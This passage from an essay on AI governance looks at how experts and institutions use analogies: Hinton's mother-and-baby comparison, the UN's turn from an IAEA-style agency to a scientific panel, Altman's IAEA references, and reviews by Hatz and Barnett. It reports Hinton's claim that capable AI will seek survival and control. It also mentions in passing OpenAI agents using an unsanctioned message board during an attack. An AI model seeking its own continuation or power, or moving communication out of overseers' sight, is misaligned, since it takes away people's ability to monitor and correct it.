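Hinton's other arguments against self-regulation compare AI companies with companies in other industries. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, he asks whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets. An alien does not sell a product or write the rules for its own industry, so he needed a comparison with companies here. Hinton seems to choose whichever comparison suits his point.

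### A mother and her baby

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it "maternal instincts". He argued that any capable AI agent will try to stay alive and gain more control, so people will be safe only if it wants to protect them, as a mother protects her much less intelligent baby (Fortune, 2025).

Hinton had already used this comparison two years earlier, as a warning, although it sounded like a new view of AI. He told Lazarus in May 2023 that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He pointed out that evolution had made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying, and that the gap in intelligence between the two was much smaller than the one he expected between people and AI.

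By 2025 he was using the same example as a model to copy. He already had the analogy, so it did not cause the change. In 2023 he was already worried that people could not stay in control of something smarter than themselves. By 2025 he had probably lost hope that they could, and was looking for any arrangement in which they might survive.

The weaknesses Hinton saw in 2023 remain, and so does the practical difficulty. He told his 2025 audience that he did not know how to build such instincts, according to Entrepreneur. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that he wants AI systems to stay committed to people even if the systems can rewrite their own programs, and notes that nobody has a reliable way to achieve this. TechCentral.ie (2026) objects that the comparison is sexist, though perhaps not intentionally.

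The comparison also fits badly with his advice to governments. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Taken literally, this means that no inspector could overrule the AI either, which leaves no role for the international body he has supported since 2024. Yet two months after the Las Vegas speech he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if governments hold back development until somebody learns how to build AI that cares about people. Still, he is a clear case of an expert who changed his leading analogy but kept much the same view of what governments should do.

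The alien comparison has a similar problem. Hinton's main hope is that developers could influence what AI wants, which he thinks is possible and in 2023 called the most urgent research question in the field. The comparison leaves this out, because people cannot choose what an alien wants. Kohler lists human influence over AI among the ways it differs from aliens.

### The UN's move from an agency to a panel

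Institutions can also change which bodies they cite as models. On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked the IAEA's combination of solid expertise and some regulatory power, but said only member states could create such an agency. Five weeks later, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models.

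That October he appointed a High-level Advisory Body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Their interim report, two months later, described what international governance of AI would have to do but left open which institution should do it. One member was Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, which reached a similar conclusion the following year in a collection on international bodies.

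In September 2024 the members recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries, among other things. They did not recommend an agency at that stage, but thought governments might need one with powers to monitor and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025.

The UN's shift from comparing AI to nuclear material, which inspectors must control, to comparing it to the climate, which scientists must study, does not clearly show a change of view. The members of the Advisory Body never rejected the nuclear comparison. They kept the option of an agency in reserve and started with the task they thought governments were ready for.

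A panel was also the easiest new body for states to accept, because it didn't require them to admit inspectors or give up power. An advisory group of 39 people, some of them from large AI companies, was likely to agree on something modest. Guterres, too, had mentioned the IPCC before the group existed. The model body appears to have been chosen because it seemed useful and achievable, and there is no sign in the public record that anyone first changed their mind about what AI is like.

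### Altman and the IAEA, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman's statements are a different kind of test, because he used the same comparison over several years while the policies he supported changed.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. He also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as evidence that countries could cooperate on a dangerous technology. The following week, he and two colleagues published a proposal for an international inspectorate.

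By July 2024 Sam Altman was less attached to the idea of an IAEA for AI. In an article for the *Washington Post* he called it only one potential model. He also suggested linking the AI safety institutes that several countries had founded, or following the example of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, which the US government helped set up in 1998. The article was mostly about making sure that democracies led by the United States, and not authoritarian governments, shaped the future of AI. In May 2025 he told senators that having to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

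At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again invoked the IAEA. He said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and especially to respond quickly as circumstances changed, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In the same speech he called regulation urgent but said that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", as Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports. He now spoke of coordination and speed, whereas in 2023 he and his colleagues had spoken of audits and limits on deployment.

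Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that Altman's company, OpenAI, asked for such a coalition in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that it wanted Washington to lead on global standards for the most advanced systems and for self-improving AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman then told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down.

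Six American technology companies, including OpenAI, also signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. Altman called it "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

Altman's position may be more consistent than this history suggests. The 2023 proposal covered only systems far more capable than people, so he could oppose government approval for the systems of 2025 and still want an inspectorate for later ones. But he told his New Delhi audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. That would have been a natural time to repeat the demand for inspections, and the published accounts of the speech do not mention one.

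Altman's circumstances offer a simpler explanation for the changes. By 2025 OpenAI was a much larger business, its rivals included Chinese companies, and the US government was hostile to new regulators. The ICANN comparison in 2024 fits a plan for American leadership, since ICANN began under American supervision and opened up to other countries later. Altman's analogy and his policy seem to have changed together at that point, but he could have settled on American leadership first and then looked for an organisation with a suitable history.

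Altman's case also shows that a listener learns little from the name of a model body. Anyone who knew only that he called for an IAEA for AI in 2023 and again in 2026 would conclude that his view had not changed.

### Other cases

Documented cases of the kind Kohler describes are few, and none clearly shows an analogy changing an expert's view on its own.

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of how long human-level AI would take from decades or more to between 5 and 20 years. He attributes the change to such systems learning to use language well sooner than he had expected. Like Hinton, he then began to warn of extinction and to support international controls, although his best-known comparisons are not to aliens. One is to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog.

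The most interesting parallel is Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that analogy is at the core of human thought. For years he was sure that AI was very far from rivaling the human mind. In a 2023 interview he said that the speed of progress had surprised him and now terrified him. He feared that people might one day understand AI as little as cockroaches understand people. Hofstadter is more likely than most to notice when an analogy has changed his mind, but he attributed the change to the machines' performance. He used the cockroach analogy to describe a fear he already had.

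Experts who kept their views when their analogy changed are easier to find among people who propose institutions. Miles Brundage is unsure whether to keep calling his plan a CERN for AI, but his doubts about the name don't change the plan. Hinton made the mother and baby his main comparison in 2025 and kept asking governments for restrictions.

These prominent people all worked on the subject for decades and had a great deal of evidence besides their analogies, so Hinton is a poor example for Kohler's claim. Kohler may be right about people with less evidence, such as a minister who first hears of AI as an alien or a new kind of weapon. The crime experiments give some support for that, since their readers had little other information.

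## What use is an analogy that fits badly?

Critics of a nuclear model for AI usually point to the differences between AI and nuclear technology. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, accepts most of those differences but defends the comparison because she thinks researchers often use it for purposes that do not need a close fit. Her review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Other writers would drop most analogies for AI, either because people mistake them for evidence or because they lead lawmakers to misclassify the technology.

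### How Hatz chose the 43 works

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She kept English-language works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She found more in their reference lists.

She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. These rules suit a study of lessons, but they favour writers who found something to learn. A writer who thinks nuclear history is irrelevant to AI has little reason to study a nuclear treaty in detail and base advice on it. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence of how often it misleads them.

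Hatz defined the nuclear domain broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry in general. She sorted the works by the problem they address.

| Problem | A case that researchers studied | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research on fission secret | Early warnings and secrecy had limited or ambiguous success |
| International security and strategy | The American-Soviet space race | Governments may compete for prestige as well as power |
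| International institutions and agreements | The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors need to be able to tell permitted systems from restricted ones |
| Safety regulation within a country | Liability law for nuclear power stations | The law could make operators liable up to a limit and require them to carry insurance |

The space race had little to do with nuclear weapons as such, and the liability rules concern accidents at commercial power stations. People who argue about "the nuclear analogy" may therefore have different comparisons in mind.

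Hatz also noticed that earlier studies tended to examine the 1940s, when scientists feared a weapon that did not yet exist, while more recent ones draw on the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. She links this change to AI's rapid development and suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can publish. The pattern is loose, since studies of military AI already used Cold War strategy in 2016 and 2017. Politics may also explain some of it. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an IAEA for AI, which gave researchers a reason to study the agency whatever stage AI had reached.

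### Three uses that need no close likeness

An analogy that fits badly can still supply useful concepts. Hatz cites a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which more power brings more risk of catastrophe, with features of a patent race, in which the first to finish gains most and nobody knows who that will be. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. The model can be useful even if AI does not resemble a bomb, as long as AI developers face roughly the incentives it assumes.

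A second use is to show what will not work. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained important secrets despite tight security. He concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system and rely on secrecy to give them time to finish the research, because ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

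The third use is to make bold proposals discussable. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, international control of a dangerous technology. They also proposed an "NPT+" that would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the benefits for the rest. The 1946 report led to the Baruch Plan, which failed, so it isn't a precedent for success. But a diplomat who raises a similar idea for AI can cite it as proof that officials of a great power once considered giving up control of their country's most important weapon.

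### Barnett's case against most analogies

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten comparisons that people use when discussing the dangers of AI, including octopuses, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett thinks such comparisons tell us almost nothing about how real systems will behave, yet give listeners the impression that the speaker has a specific and credible model of AI. This can happen even if the speaker only meant to illustrate a point.

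People also choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, had repeated a comparison with raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner when grown. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature could turn out to be dangerous. It isn't evidence that AI probably will, because a comparison with the dog would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

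Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy: explaining an idea, putting a picture in someone's head, and serving as one of a class of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. He thinks only the third can support a conclusion, and only weakly until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including contrary ones.

Barnett was writing about how AI might behave, but his objection applies equally to international bodies proposed as models for governing it. An advocate of inspection will cite the IAEA, while an opponent can cite the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Steven Hoffman's study of treaties comes closer to what Barnett wants because it covers many of them. But someone still has to decide which cases belong together, and the success rate would differ between treaties in general, arms control treaties and agencies that regulate commercial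 technology.

Barnett would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself, and some questions can be answered that way. Calculating that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 35,000 advanced chips for 100 days doesn't require comparing chips to uranium. But no calculation will show whether China would admit foreign inspectors or whether the United States would accept an adverse report. The best evidence on those questions is how governments have behaved in other cases, so analogies are still useful there.

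It is hard to describe a technology that does not yet exist without comparing it to something, and Barnett's own forecast is an example. He expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society" and shaped by people to fill human roles, which made one reader think of children. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to evoke a picture, and then added a note to the post saying that it was not an argument.

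### The "Digital Gorilla" and the analogy trap

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure so that existing laws will cover it. They say the EU's AI Act does all three. It requires checks before sale, as for a product, imposes disclosure duties, as for an online platform, and sorts systems into risk levels by where people use them, as for infrastructure.

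They compare this with the treatment of cryptocurrency in the United States, where a digital asset can be property for tax purposes, a commodity for one regulator and, if it meets a legal test, a security for another. This is a weak example of a trap, because a tax office and a market regulator ask different questions and both answers can be right.

Their stronger point is that rules they think borrow from product law focus on the moment a system reaches the market, when its developers have already settled the design. A regulator who looks only at each use of a system may also miss the combined effect of many uses, for example when one company's chatbot influences the news that millions of people read.

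Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and companies. A system would qualify if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to plan around its operations and cannot easily bypass it. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or should be a legal person.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that institutions normally learn by analogy, but think lawmakers have chosen the wrong ones. They explain their own idea by comparison with companies, which the law treats as actors although nobody thinks a company has a mind. Their remedies include duties like those of company directors, limits that expire like emergency powers, and a division of authority modelled on American federalism. The comparison with companies needs the same scrutiny as the analogies they reject. A court can fine a company or take its assets,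 but an AI system usually owns nothing, and they leave open who should pay when one causes harm.

The proposal also offers little guidance on an international body. It assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it would need major changes before it could be the basis for an agreement that includes China.

### How much likeness do the three uses need?

Hatz writes that her three uses benefit from "some minimal commonality" but not from the close similarity that copying a policy would require. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines two situations as analogous when the same relations hold in each, even if the things involved have little in common. Uranium and chips are very different materials, but in both cases a few suppliers control something that many states want. A lesson about withholding supplies depends on that relation rather than on the materials.

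Ord's warning about secrecy draws on a failure rather than a success, but it has the same form as an argument for copying an institution, and it also assumes that the two cases are alike in the relevant ways. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a collection published on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that governments regulate cigarettes, AI is like cigarettes in the relevant ways, and so governments should regulate AI. Ord argues that the Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets, AI developers are like it in the relevant ways, and so they will not keep theirs.

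Several of the differences strengthen Ord's warning. The Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was a guarded site in wartime, while AI researchers change employers and live where they like. If secrets escaped from Los Alamos, they will probably escape from AI labs too. But leaks would not necessarily put rivals close behind. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test. Four years would be a very long lead in AI, and might be enough to finish the safety research. Ord's advice is still prudent, but it depends on how quickly a rival could use what it stole.

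Hatz also thinks researchers learn something useful when they find that a nuclear policy will not suit AI because the two technologies differ. Drawing this lesson takes even more judgement, because not every difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the relevance of a likeness or difference depends on the conclusion being drawn. Chips give off no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder to find than hidden plutonium, but this is irrelevant when an inspector is counting chips that a company has declared. To know which differences matter, a researcher has to know why the nuclear policy worked, which is also the hard part of any argument for copying an existing body.

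Suppose the IAEA succeeded because its inspectors could weigh nuclear material, and nobody can weigh a trained model. This difference removes one reason to expect an AI inspectorate to succeed, but it doesn't show that the inspectorate would fail, since its inspectors might find another method.

Hatz is therefore right that a useful warning does not require AI and nuclear technology to be similar overall. But "minimal" is misleading, because a warning depends on a few specific similarities, and establishing them can take as much work as justifying a proposal to copy the IAEA.

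An analogy seems to need less similarity to its subject when it is used to supply concepts, since borrowing a term commits nobody to a conclusion. But the term can still affect what people look for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, and so searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way.

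Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea of deterrence by sabotage "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The name makes the idea easy to grasp, but it may also suggest that this deterrence would be as stable as that between two superpowers that could each survive an attack and strike back. A government that hopes to stop a rival's project by sabotage has to act before the project succeeds, so it has a reason to strike early. The comparison is useful if it leads readers to notice this difference, but it does harm if they take the stability for granted.

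An analogy needs the least likeness when its purpose is to make an idea discussable, because the listener only has to consider the idea. Darwin compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals, and claimed only that the comparison made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree" and so worth testing. A precedent for international control can likewise make a proposal about AI worth discussing. But precedents can make bad ideas discussable too. For example, an official who favours bombing a rival's data centres could cite the American generals who wanted to attack the Soviet atomic programme.

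### Does starting from functions avoid analogy?

Ho and colleagues, and later Microsoft, recommended deciding what an international body should do before choosing an existing body as its model. This seems to avoid the dispute over analogies, because listing tasks doesn't require comparing AI with anything.

How well an analogy fits matters when someone asks whether states could carry out the tasks. Suppose a designer decides that AI needs an organisation to check how well governments supervise their companies. The best reason to think this possible is that ICAO does it for aviation. But ICAO's means of pressure is each country's control of its airspace. The designer still has to show that governments have something similar for AI.

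Analogies can also affect which tasks make the list. Existing organisations set standards, monitor compliance and build scientific consensus, so a designer who has studied them will think of these tasks first. The designer can more easily overlook a task that no organisation has ever performed, such as checking what thousands of AI agents are saying to one another. Ho and colleagues drew up their list in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board during the attack on Hugging Face.

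Several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed combine parts of the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO in one design. Hatz presents this as a response to the limits of any single model, and it lets designers leave out the parts that do not fit. The IPCC's record supports the part of the design that assesses research and the IAEA's supports the part that inspects, but neither is evidence that one organisation could do both. Governments might be less frank with scientists who work for the same organisation as the inspectors.

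Starting from functions is still the better method, because it divides one vague comparison into several narrow ones that people can check. It hides the analogies only if the designer stops after listing the tasks and assumes that someone can perform them.

### Better ways to use analogies

Defenders and critics of analogies agree on more practical advice than their dispute suggests. Hatz reports that the researchers she reviewed consistently state where AI and nuclear technology differ, and she values comparisons partly for the differences they reveal. It therefore makes sense to state the most damaging difference first. For example, an advocate of chip inspections could begin by admitting that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. The proposal would then be about preventing or delaying dangerous training runs, and critics would not need to prove that software is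 unlike plutonium.

Comparing several bodies also helps. A usual guideline, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an argument is stronger when several analogies support the same conclusion. The analogies should be reasonably independent, however. ICAO and the FATF both seem to show that outside pressure can make governments enforce international standards, but Morse traces the success of both to American support, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be.

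Barnett would have writers include the cases they would rather leave out. One of his critics, who thought that persuading the public requires analogies, similarly suggested that a writer put a rival analogy beside the preferred one and explain why the preferred one fits better or where AI falls between them. For inspection, a writer could put the IAEA beside the biological weapons treaty, and would then have to explain which of the two outcomes is more likely given that companies own the AI systems.

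It also helps to name the episode, because "the nuclear analogy" might mean the secrecy of 1940, the plan of 1946 or the treaty of 1968, and each supports different advice. Saying whether a comparison is meant as illustration or evidence would answer much of Barnett's complaint.

Comparisons also go out of date. Hatz expects the most useful precedent to change as AI develops, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want institutions that can revise or revoke AI's powers as conditions change. An agreement could apply both ideas by requiring its members to check every few years whether the conditions they borrowed from an older body still hold.

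Some analogies can be tested before anyone relies on them. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, and he thought it would probably attract lightning too, but he ended the list with "Let the experiment be made." Governments could similarly test inspection by asking a willing company to hide an undeclared training run in one of its data centres and sending a team to look for it.
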